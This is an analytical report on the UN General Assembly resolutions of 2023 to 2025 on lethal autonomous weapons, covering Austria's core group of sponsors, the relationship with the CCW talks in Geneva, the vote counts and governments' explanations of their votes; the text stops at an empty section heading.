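# The core sponsors of UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2025

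## Why Austria and its partners went to the General Assembly

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025 (78/241, 79/62 and 80/57). Austria drafted the resolutions with a cross-regional group of mostly small and middle-sized states, and large majorities voted for all three. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under an arms treaty whose members decide by consensus, but by 2023 they had agreed on some guiding principles but no binding rules.

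An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN titles use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, emphasizes the role of sensors. Its *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) explains that after a person switches the system on, the processing of sensor data determines what it hits, and exactly where and when. Not all such systems use AI, and some weapons with autonomous functions are decades old. The campaign accepts that users of these older weapons have generally kept meaningful control, because the kinds of target, the area and the length of operation were limited. It is concerned about newer systems that work without that control, and about AI making them harder to predict.

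In 2023 states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, so two governments could endorse the same ban and have different weapons in mind. When states voted on the first draft resolution that November, Iran and Türkiye both complained about the lack of one, and China objected that the text confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

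### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The Geneva treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It has a general framework and five protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any member state may propose a further protocol. The 1995 protocol set an encouraging precedent by banning blinding lasers before anyone had used them. By July 2023, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 CCW member states, compared with 193 in the UN.

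Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In December 2016 the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of governments, open to all CCW members. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Its later task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, the agenda for its 2026 sessions). The last phrase kept all the governments in the talks, because an instrument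 could be a treaty protocol or a political declaration.

Consensus in this setting means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who both work at UNODA, point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state can join a consensus while disliking much of the text. But a single objection is enough to stop a decision. The consensus rule has helped bring militarily significant states into the CCW, including some that doubt the need for any new law, and it has made progress there difficult. Ebo and Prizeman also describe a side effect in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body. When one delegation objects, other governments that agree with it can stay silent, so fewer states appear to be opposed than actually are.

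Objections unrelated to weapons can also disrupt the CCW's work. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless other states restricted observers' participation, so the meeting had to go ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

States have bypassed the consensus rule before. They negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN after the CCW had stalled. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who later spoke for his country on autonomous weapons, was one of the architects of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A conference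 that could vote adopted that treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, which could encourage states planning a vote on autonomous weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part, which could also serve as a warning to them.

### How the Assembly makes a resolution

One state, the main sponsor, writes a draft and opens it to co-sponsors, which add their names on an electronic portal. Under the United Nations' *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals*, which cover plenary drafts, states that sign before submission are named on the draft itself. States that sign later are named on a supplementary list, which closes at adoption. First Committee drafts also list early and late co-sponsors separately. A name on the original draft is therefore the better sign of early involvement, though it does not prove that the state helped write it.

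Disarmament drafts go first to the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat. Sponsors negotiate there, usually after tabling a draft, and may revise the text to win votes. Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on one paragraph, so it can record an objection to that paragraph and still support the whole draft. Votes are common in the First Committee. By Ebo and Prizeman's count, it adopted 63 proposals in the 2025 session, 49 of them by vote, and held 160 votes on single paragraphs. The full Assembly, meeting in plenary, then votes on the drafts the Committee has approved. A majority decides at both stages, so no single state can block a draft.

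The drawback is that a resolution of this kind does not bind states. The Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff, for instance to collect views, write a report or organise a meeting, but it can only make recommendations to governments. Putting a text to the vote has a drawback too. Ebo and Prizeman note that diplomats are then less likely to treat its wording as "agreed language", which they like to reuse in later documents without negotiating it again.

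### The joint statement of October 2022

Austria started with a joint statement, a smaller step than a resolution. Kmentt, then head of disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry, read it out in the First Committee on 21 October 2022 on behalf of 70 states. According to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), which reprints the text and lists the signatories, it was the largest cross-regional statement on the subject up to then.

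The 70 states declared that autonomy in weapons raises "serious concerns from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives", a phrase that reappeared in the 2023 resolution. They noted growing agreement on what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and regulate the others. They insisted that humans must remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. They praised the work of the GGE but admitted that it had proved hard to turn into concrete outcomes. They urged the CCW's members to take up the matter more intensively "together with all UN Member States", wording that helped prepare for the move to New York.

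Austria got the United States, the United Kingdom and France to sign the 2022 joint statement alongside governments that wanted a treaty, mostly by leaving disputed questions open. *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022), by Article 36, a disarmament organisation that favours a treaty, reports that the drafters emphasised common ground and left open whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only way forward. The wording supports this account. The signatories wanted humans to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement", which includes nearly everyone's preferred terms, and they acknowledged in the same text that states understand these terms differently. They would regulate "where appropriate and necessary". China, India, Israel and Russia still did not sign. The 70 signatures are good evidence that many governments were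 worried and wanted some agreed limits, but not that they supported any particular rule.

Article 36 wanted states to use 2023 to choose between a free-standing negotiation and one with a UN mandate. States held conferences first. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on 23 and 24 February 2023, Luxembourg hosted a conference on 25 and 26 April, and Trinidad and Tobago hosted another regional one on 5 and 6 September. The Assembly later acknowledged all three, along with a Dutch summit in February, in resolution 78/241, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The Costa Rica conference had the clearest result. There, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states agreed on a communiqué, which the campaign counts among the regional calls for urgent treaty negotiations.

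On 20 September 2023, two weeks after the meeting in Trinidad and Tobago, states discussed the planned resolution at the UN in Geneva. Austria had ten co-sponsors by then. Its ambassador there, Schweitzer, argued that technology was advancing faster than the talks and that a resolution would give them new momentum, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023). The sponsors proposed only to ask the Secretary-General for a report, which was neither of Article 36's two options.

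### The sponsors' reasons

Kmentt, by then Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, gave the fullest account of the strategy in April 2026 at a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific. The law blog Opinio Juris published it in August. Kmentt (2026) argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that one forum is not enough.

Part of his argument is that taking the subject to the Assembly would "democratize" the discussion. Many states, particularly in Asia and the Pacific, have never joined the CCW, and some that have joined have too few diplomats to follow its talks. Although few countries are developing these weapons, all will face the consequences, because the weapons will be fairly cheap and will spread easily. The need for wider participation seems to me the easiest of his points to confirm from what other states did. Indonesia, which was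 not a sponsor, said it voted for the 2023 draft because the dialogue needed to include states outside the CCW.

He also thinks the Geneva talks are too narrow. The GGE concentrates on applying humanitarian law, which leaves out arms races, accidental escalation, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and human rights law. Human rights law matters because, as he observed, autonomous weapons will also be used outside military operations. Some of the sponsors raised human rights at the New York meeting in May 2025. Ireland expressed deep concern about the right to life, and Austria and Costa Rica asked who would answer for an unlawful killing, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

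Another reason was to put pressure on the expert group (GGE). Kmentt said that with the resolutions, the Assembly set out "clear expectations towards the GGE" and showed that the wider world wanted results. He had been blunter in late 2024, when he told Arms Control Today for *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the group "must certainly progress to negotiations on a legally binding instrument" and that other forums, including the Assembly, had to generate momentum for regulation.

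Kmentt was an advocate looking back, seven months before the Review Conference at which he hoped for a decision, so his account may make the planning seem more orderly than it was. There is also a tension in his account, because if the Assembly's role is to push the GGE, states outside the CCW gain a voice but still have no say in the decision. It is also unclear why a government willing to stand alone in Geneva would mind losing a vote in New York. The pressure probably works better on governments that would otherwise let it object for them, because a recorded vote lists every state by name.

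Opponents of the plan, and several states that voted for it, feared that a second forum would weaken the GGE, where the military powers take part. Russia called the GGE "the only and best forum", and the United States voted yes but refused to support any "parallel process" (United Nations, 2023).

### Who the core group was

The group that worked with Austria has no official membership list, and unofficial lists differ. Kmentt named ten partners for the 2023 resolution: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. In September 2023, Stop Killer Robots also named ten, but included Germany instead of Brazil.

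Austria's first draft resolution, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), had 27 sponsors when tabled, including Germany but not Brazil. Brazil was also not among the 16 states that signed later. The 16 initial sponsors of the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) included Brazil but not Germany, as did the 21 sponsors of the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Kmentt seems to have attributed the later group of sponsors to the 2023 draft.

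| State | Kmentt, 2026 | Stop Killer Robots, 2023 | 2023 draft as tabled | 2024 draft as tabled | 2025 draft as tabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Switzerland | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Brazil | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Germany | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

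Thirteen states sponsored all three drafts as tabled, and all thirteen had signed the 2022 joint statement. Ten of them are also on both lists of Austria's partners, and the term "core group" best fits those ten, plus Germany in 2023 and Brazil from 2024. The other three, Kiribati, Liechtenstein and Malta, are on neither list. Belgium is the only NATO member among the thirteen. Ten NATO members sponsored the 2023 draft as tabled, but only Belgium did so in 2024 and 2025.

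Austria gave most of the public explanation, partly because the Assembly does not let sponsors explain their votes. The other sponsors' reasons are easier to trace through what they did elsewhere. Costa Rica hosted the first of the regional conferences. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that its ambassador, Maritza Chan, was chairing the First Committee when the New York consultations opened in May 2025. The Philippines planned a conference for the end of 2023, and with New Zealand and Australia it hosted the meeting at which Kmentt gave his account. Mexico objected to the consensus rule itself, telling the First Committee in October 2024 that consensus could no longer count as an "imperative" and complaining of a veto power that served a few states.

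Brazil stands out among the core sponsors as a large country that had not signed the 2022 statement and became a sponsor only in 2024. Because it was not yet a sponsor in 2023, it could explain its vote for Austria's draft that year. It argued that the GGE "might benefit from the fresher views of a wider audience", in the words of the United Nations summary. On the same morning, however, it abstained on a resolution about the cluster munitions treaty, objecting that a negotiation parallel to the CCW did nothing to strengthen the CCW.

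## The 2023 resolution: asking every state for its views

Austria submitted its draft to the First Committee as L.56 on 11 October 2023. Six days earlier, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had jointly called on governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres had first set that date in July, in the policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*, according to Stop Killer Robots' *5 reasons why* (2023). Austria later fully supported the joint call and wrote that this could be our generation's "Oppenheimer Moment", but the sponsors' draft included neither the treaty nor the date.

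### What the sponsors asked for

Resolution 78/241 has nine preambular paragraphs, which give background and reasons, and four operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly takes a position or makes a request.

In operative paragraph 1 the Assembly stresses the "urgent need for the international community to address the challenges and concerns" that these weapons raise, "in particular through" the GGE. In paragraph 2 it asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on those concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report to the next session with the replies in an annex. Paragraph 3 extends the invitation to regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, but their views were to appear only in the annex. Paragraph 4 puts lethal autonomous weapons systems on the provisional agenda for 2024, so the Assembly would return to the subject whether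 or not the Geneva talks had made progress.

The resolution did not require governments to do anything. Stop Killer Robots told states before the vote that the resolution did not explicitly call for treaty negotiations and that they could decide later how to proceed. In the preamble, the sponsors credited the GGE with "significant progress", while Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) judged that a decade of talks had failed to produce a substantive outcome. The sponsors also acknowledged that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

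Because the draft was modest, it won votes from governments that did not want a treaty yet. By Stop Killer Robots' count in September 2023, about 100 states supported negotiating new law, and 164 voted for the draft in November. The United States and Australia both told the Committee that it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument, but voted yes because they thought a report could help the GGE. A yes vote was therefore weak evidence of what a government would accept later. In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), the campaign welcomed the result but regretted that the text "does not go far enough to call for negotiations".

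### Sponsors and votes

The United Nations record of the draft lists 27 sponsors when Austria submitted it and 16 more that signed later, 43 in all. Fifteen of the 43 were NATO members, nearly half the alliance, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had signed the 2022 joint statement, voted for the draft but did not sponsor it. Seven of the 16 later sponsors were Latin American or Caribbean states. Only two sponsors, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were African, which is few for a group that presented itself as cross-regional, although most African states voted in favour.

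The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The meeting record, *First Committee, 28th meeting* (UN General Assembly, 2023), shows that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

The plenary adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. This was twelve fewer yes votes than in the Committee. A comparison with Human Rights Watch's list shows that Madagascar and South Sudan moved from voting in favour to abstaining, while Niger moved from voting against to abstaining. The other ten yes votes were lost to lower turnout, as 167 states voted in the plenary, compared with 177 in the Committee.

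The date probably explains the turnout. According to UNODA's yearbook, the Assembly voted on most disarmament texts on 4 December but held back six that would cost money, because its budget committee had to examine them first. Austria's was one of the six, so the Assembly voted on it on 22 December, three days before Christmas. The figures in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* support this explanation. Each of the other four resolutions put to a vote on 22 December received eight to twelve fewer yes votes than in committee. The resolutions on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, which the Assembly voted on on 4 December, each received nine more.

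### Where the resistance lay

Delegations asked for separate votes on eleven of the thirteen paragraphs, in the Committee and again in the plenary. The two exceptions were the preambular paragraphs on the promise of new technologies and on the good work of the GGE. The table shows votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Subject of the paragraph | First Committee | Plenary | Against in the First Committee |
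|---|---|---|---|
| International law, including human rights law, applies | 148-1-12 | 139-1-12 | India |
| Humanitarian, legal, security and ethical concerns | 151-0-11 | 139-0-12 | none |
| Risks to global security and regional stability | 149-1-13 | 137-1-14 | India |
| Human Rights Council resolution of 2022 | 148-5-8 | 137-5-9 | Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| International and regional conferences of 2023 | 147-4-11 | 136-4-12 | Belarus, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
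| Contributions by civil society and others | 152-0-12 | 140-0-13 | none |
| The Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace | 152-0-13 | 138-0-14 | none |
| Operative 1: "urgent need" to act | 154-0-12 | 140-0-13 | none |
| Operative 2: report on states' views | 150-0-16 | 139-0-14 | none |
| Operative 3: views of civil society, industry and others | 152-3-9 | 139-3-10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Operative 4: agenda item for 2024 | 154-3-9 | 140-3-10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |

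No state voted against the "urgent need" clause or the request for a report. Russia abstained on both, but it firmly objected to asking outsiders for their views and to taking up the subject again the next year. India voted against the resolution as a whole but abstained on all four operative paragraphs. The only individual paragraphs it voted against were in the preamble.

The paragraph on human rights drew the most votes against, though it only noted that the Human Rights Council, the UN's human rights body in Geneva, had adopted a resolution on new military technologies by consensus in October 2022. Iran said it supported human rights in principle but did not think they belonged in the First Committee. It also objected to the paragraph on conferences because one of the events had deliberately excluded some UN members.

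The request for a report drew the most abstentions, 16 in the Committee. Four of the abstaining states, Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa, voted for the resolution as a whole. Only South Africa gave reasons, arguing that CCW members had already made their views clear in Geneva, that states should respect the integrity of that process, and that the report would be expensive.

The United Arab Emirates voted for every operative paragraph but abstained on the text as a whole. The only individual paragraphs on which it abstained were in the preamble, on the general concerns, the security risks and the conferences. It did not explain its votes at the meeting.

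### How governments explained their votes

Seventeen delegations explained their votes. Most of them, whichever way they had voted, called the CCW or its expert group the right place to address autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether a report by the Secretary-General would help or harm the work there.

Russia's delegate, Belousov, told the Committee that the draft was "aimed at undermining" the GGE, where all the states with significant research in the field took part and where humanitarian concerns were balanced against defence interests. He warned that moving the subject to another forum would split the discussion. He also opposed any treaty or moratorium, arguing that existing law was enough, and called the draft one-sided because autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. He had a point about the draft's balance, since the sponsors said that new technologies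 in general might benefit civilians but did not say this about autonomous weapons in particular.

The other critics shared Russia's preference for Geneva without sharing all of its reasons:

- **India** regarded parallel mandates as a duplication of effort. It wanted agreement on definitions first and objected to the mention of regional stability, a concept on which it saw no agreement.
- **China** feared that a new discussion in the Assembly would damage the existing one. Unlike Russia, it supported a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed what such weapons were.
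- **Israel** valued the CCW for balancing military and humanitarian considerations, and considered humanitarian law sufficient for any future use of these weapons. Like India and China, it insisted on keeping the word "lethal", without which it expected the debate to become too broad.
- **Türkiye** also thought existing law sufficient and preferred to begin with a code of conduct and confidence-building measures.

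China's position matters most here because it separates where states should discuss autonomous weapons from whether the law should ban them. A state that abstained in New York did not necessarily oppose a ban, although China's conditions for one were loose enough to postpone it indefinitely.

The United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea voted yes. With Canada and the United Kingdom, they had proposed "draft articles" in the GGE that would spell out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and they treated the resolution as an aid to that work. The United States wanted the report to be "balanced" and to look for progress that everyone could accept, and South Korea warned against "an arbitrary deadline".

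Other supporters wanted more, including Argentina and Pakistan, which favoured a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations and saw the Assembly as a way to hear from states that were absent in Geneva. Egypt criticised the GGE most harshly, calling its progress "quite minimal" and blaming states that believed they could keep absolute dominance in the technology. Brazil, which chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, praised the group's achievements but still voted for the draft. It advised waiting for the CCW's November meeting before settling what the group should do next.

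### Was the resolution aimed at the Geneva talks?

As sponsors, Austria and its partners could not answer Russia in an explanation of vote. Their reply at the time was in the resolution's wording, which names the GGE as the main channel for action. The sponsors had moved towards their critics and had won over some of them. Poland, which voted yes, found the link to the GGE satisfactory. Even Türkiye, which abstained, appreciated "the amendments made to the draft resolution to emphasize the role of the CCW", though it still saw a risk of a competing process.

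Kmentt later answered the charge more directly. He presented the Assembly's work as support for the GGE and hoped the group's own text would become the basis for future negotiations. He also argued that the later consultations in New York let the group's chair take in a wider range of views.

Russia was right that the sponsors' agenda item opened a second forum for the discussion, and they probably could not have put pressure on the Geneva talks without it. But the resolution took nothing away from the GGE, and the sponsors had not asked for a rival negotiation. The charge that it undermined the group would have been stronger if the GGE had lost its mandate or its members soon afterwards.

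Human Rights Watch reports that on 17 November, sixteen days after the Committee vote, CCW members gave the group a new mandate to meet for up to 20 days over the next two years and draw up "elements of an instrument". The group was to report to the Review Conference in 2026. The mandate did not let the group negotiate a protocol, but it did require a text, which the chair later drafted as the rolling text. The CCW decides by consensus, so Russia and India could have blocked the decision but did not.

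There is no direct evidence that the vote in New York changed any government's position, though it may have made denying the GGE a mandate more awkward. The timing is consistent with the vote having had an effect, but the CCW's annual meeting was due in November anyway. On 1 November the United States, Australia and Japan were already telling the Committee that they hoped for a strong mandate, and South Korea noted that the mandate was under discussion.

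### What the replies showed

UNODA wrote to all governments on 1 February 2024, and the Secretary-General's report, A/79/88, followed on 1 July. It runs to 179 pages, most of them replies. Individual replies came from 42 UN members, among them China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, so some governments submitted views even though they had voted against the resolution or abstained. Despite the invitation to industry, the annex for outside contributors has sections only for the ICRC and civil society, and none for companies.

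More replies arrived after the deadline. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 91 replies by August. Of these, 58 came from states, groups of states or intergovernmental organisations, including 49 from individual states. It sorted the 58 as follows:

| Position | Submissions out of 58 |
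|---|---|
| Some form of prohibitions and/or regulations | 47 |
| A standard of human control | 36 |
| Negotiation of a legally binding instrument | 35 |
| The CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum | 27 |
| A ban on systems that target people | 12 |

These figures count submissions, so several governments appear more than once. Costa Rica, for example, sent its own reply and backed two joint ones, both calling for a treaty. Governments with strong views were presumably more likely to reply. About three quarters of the UN's members sent no individual reply. That is disappointing for an exercise meant to hear from every state, though UN officials had complained in 2023 of low response rates to similar requests on nuclear disarmament.

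The categories also overlap. Bulgaria and Chile favoured Geneva but also wanted new law, in the form of a binding CCW protocol. Costa Rica asked for an open negotiating mandate within the UN, while Brazil backed further work in the GGE but wanted "all avenues of negotiation" explored. Australia opposed both a treaty for now and a general standard of human control, arguing that humanitarian law contains no express requirement of that kind.

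The Secretary-General's own summary gives no counts and instead uses phrases such as "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed". Many states supported the two-tier approach, and many considered the GGE the appropriate forum. Several wanted a treaty, and several thought existing law sufficient. The idea of the Assembly itself beginning negotiations appears only as a view that "was expressed", which suggests that very few governments had proposed it.

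In his conclusions, Guterres went further than the replies. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 and described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that must not be crossed". He tried to satisfy both sides on the choice of forum. He urged CCW members to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible and asked other states to join the group's work as observers, but he also encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the subject. He suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the report, and Austria took up that suggestion in its next draft.

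## The 2024 resolution: talks in New York

Austria prepared for the next Assembly session by hosting an international conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended, including officials from 144 states. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) calls it the biggest gathering on autonomous weapons held outside the UN until then. The foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone joined their Austrian host, Alexander Schallenberg, and Pope Francis sent a message, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024). Two other core sponsors, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, had held regional conferences in the months before.

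### What Vienna was for

Austria wanted to build support for a treaty and bring that support to New York. The Austrian Foreign Ministry (2024) announced in the programme that Austria would submit the conference summary to the Secretary-General for the report that the Assembly had requested in 2023. In that summary, Schallenberg found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach and affirmed a "strong commitment" to work urgently for an international legal instrument. As a chair's summary, it was the host's own document and did not commit the other governments at the conference.

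States still disagreed about where to negotiate. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland among the majority that favoured treaty negotiations. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States considered the CCW the most appropriate forum. Klare describes most participants as ready to abandon the CCW, which is probably too strong, since Brazil and Chile backed further work in Geneva in their written replies to the Secretary-General.

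The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE from 2024, also spoke in Vienna. He said he hoped the attention would "energize our discussion" in Geneva (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, 2024).

### What the Assembly decided

The United Nations' *Briefing on the First Committee Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) lists a Geneva briefing on the planned resolution, open to states, on 26 September. Austria submitted the draft to the First Committee as L.77 on 17 October. The draft has twelve operative paragraphs, up from four in 2023, and became resolution 79/62.

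The resolution's main decision was to hold "open informal consultations" in New York for two days in 2025. At such meetings states exchange views but do not negotiate a text or vote. The consultations were to take place "in full complementarity with" the GGE in Geneva, support its mandate and, if possible, follow one of its meetings. The Assembly invited the GGE's Chair to brief the participants. It also encouraged all states to join the CCW or attend the GGE as observers, and called on the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025". Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024) notes that the GGE's mandate already included this date.

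The consultations differed from the GGE in who could take part and what they could discuss. Full participation was open to all UN members and observer states, regional organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry. Participants could discuss anything in the Secretary-General's report, including matters the GGE had not yet covered in detail.

On a treaty, the Assembly only noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" for one, and left out his 2026 deadline.

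### How the sponsors ended up with two days

Kmentt told Arms Control Today he regretted that the text authorised only two days of talks and lacked a more explicit focus on crafting international regulations. This suggests that the sponsors had wanted longer talks aimed more directly at new rules, though not necessarily a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the resolution contains no such mandate because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed one. The sponsors may have proposed negotiations and had to give them up, or they may never have tried because they knew the United States would object. The United States preferred voluntary limits. In November 2023 it had published a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, which Klare describes as the main alternative to a treaty.

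Article 36 attributes the two-day limit to a "concerted push" by states that opposed discussions outside the CCW. It does not name them, but says many have known military ambitions in the field and presumes they feared an outcome they could not veto. Stop Killer Robots likewise blames "a small number of highly-militarised states" in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). All three organisations wanted a treaty and had reason to blame its opponents, but Kmentt's regret supports their account.

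The votes also support it. The United States voted for every paragraph on the consultations and for the resolution as a whole, though it changed its vote on the resolution a year later. In the First Committee, it abstained only on the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty. It had vigorously opposed a stronger text, so it is unlikely to have voted this way unless the sponsors had met its main demands. The Committee voted on L.77 under its original number, without the "Rev.1" that marks a revised draft, so most of the bargaining seems to have taken place before 17 October.

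Kmentt nevertheless welcomed the new venue, arguing that states were integrating autonomy into weapons so urgently that "we need to really elevate the issue much higher on the political agenda". Two days of talks could plausibly raise the issue's political profile, but could do little to produce rules.

Campaigners were less satisfied. Before the vote, Stop Killer Robots (2024) had called the draft a "positive step forward" and urged states to support it. Afterwards the campaign called it a "small step" and found it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to launch treaty negotiations. It acknowledged that the sponsors had worked hard to make the resolution support the GGE.

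### Fewer sponsors

The United Nations record lists 28 sponsors for the resolution, down from 43 in 2023. Sixteen were listed when Austria tabled the draft, and 12 signed later. Nineteen of the 2023 sponsors did not sponsor it, including Denmark, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Brazil, Malawi, Paraguay and the State of Palestine, a UN observer, were new. The number of NATO members among the sponsors fell from 15 to 3 (Belgium, Croatia and Norway).

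Denmark, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands do not seem to have given public reasons for leaving. The Netherlands had an obvious reason, since its ambassador was chairing the GGE and needed the trust of governments that saw the resolution as a threat to the group. This does not explain why so many others left.

A more general explanation is that the sponsors were now asking for a meeting in New York, whereas in 2023 they had asked only for a report. This fits Italy best, since it had defended the CCW in Vienna and in the Committee abstained only on the paragraph that set the two days in New York. Germany is harder to explain because it had favoured treaty negotiations in Vienna. Like Denmark and the Netherlands, it voted for every paragraph put to a separate vote. These three governments were evidently willing to support the talks but no longer wanted to sponsor the resolution.

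### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it both times. According to the United Nations roll call, six eastern European countries abstained in the plenary: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The other nine countries that abstained were China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Fiji and Nicaragua.

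In the 2024 plenary, 14 more states voted yes than in 2023. Human Rights Watch celebrated the "record number" of yes votes, but the increase came from higher turnout. In 2024, 184 states voted, compared with 167 in 2023, when the vote took place on the Friday before Christmas. The share voting yes fell from 91 to 90 per cent. In the Committee, where 177 states voted in both years, yes votes fell by three.

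India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, abstained in 2024. Mali moved from no to yes and the United Arab Emirates from abstention to yes, while North Korea moved from abstention to no.

Delegations voted separately on 19 of the 28 paragraphs at the request of Russia and Israel, according to Reaching Critical Will. The table shows the votes in favour, votes against and abstentions for the 13 paragraphs that at least one state opposed. The names come from the Committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024).

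| Subject of the paragraph | First Committee | Plenary | Against in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 resolution | 146-1-9 | 148-1-9 | Russia |
| International law, including human rights law, applies | 142-1-11 | 145-1-10 | India |
| Risks to global security and regional stability | 144-1-11 | 145-1-11 | India |
| Human Rights Council resolution of 2022 | 146-2-7 | 148-2-7 | Belarus, Russia |
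| International and regional conferences | 147-5-5 | 149-5-4 | Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria |
| The Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-2-19 | 138-1-20 | Poland, Russia |
| Operative 1: appreciation of the Secretary-General's report | 143-1-12 | 146-1-12 | Israel |
| Operative 7: consultations in 2025 | 133-3-19 | 136-2-20 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| Operative 8: briefing by the GGE Chair | 134-3-18 | 138-2-19 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
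| Operative 9: two days in New York, open to all | 131-4-20 | 134-3-21 | Belarus, Israel, Poland, Russia |
| Operative 10: UN support for the consultations | 135-3-18 | 135-2-19 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| Operative 11: timing after a GGE meeting | 134-3-18 | 137-2-19 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| Operative 12: agenda item for 2025 | 144-2-9 | 150-2-8 | Belarus, Russia |

The New York talks and the calls for a treaty drew the most resistance. In the Committee, Canada, Czechia, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea abstained on the consultations, but they voted for the whole resolution in the plenary. No delegation, not even Russia, forced a vote on the three operative paragraphs that deal only with the CCW and the GGE.

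### The abstentions in eastern Europe

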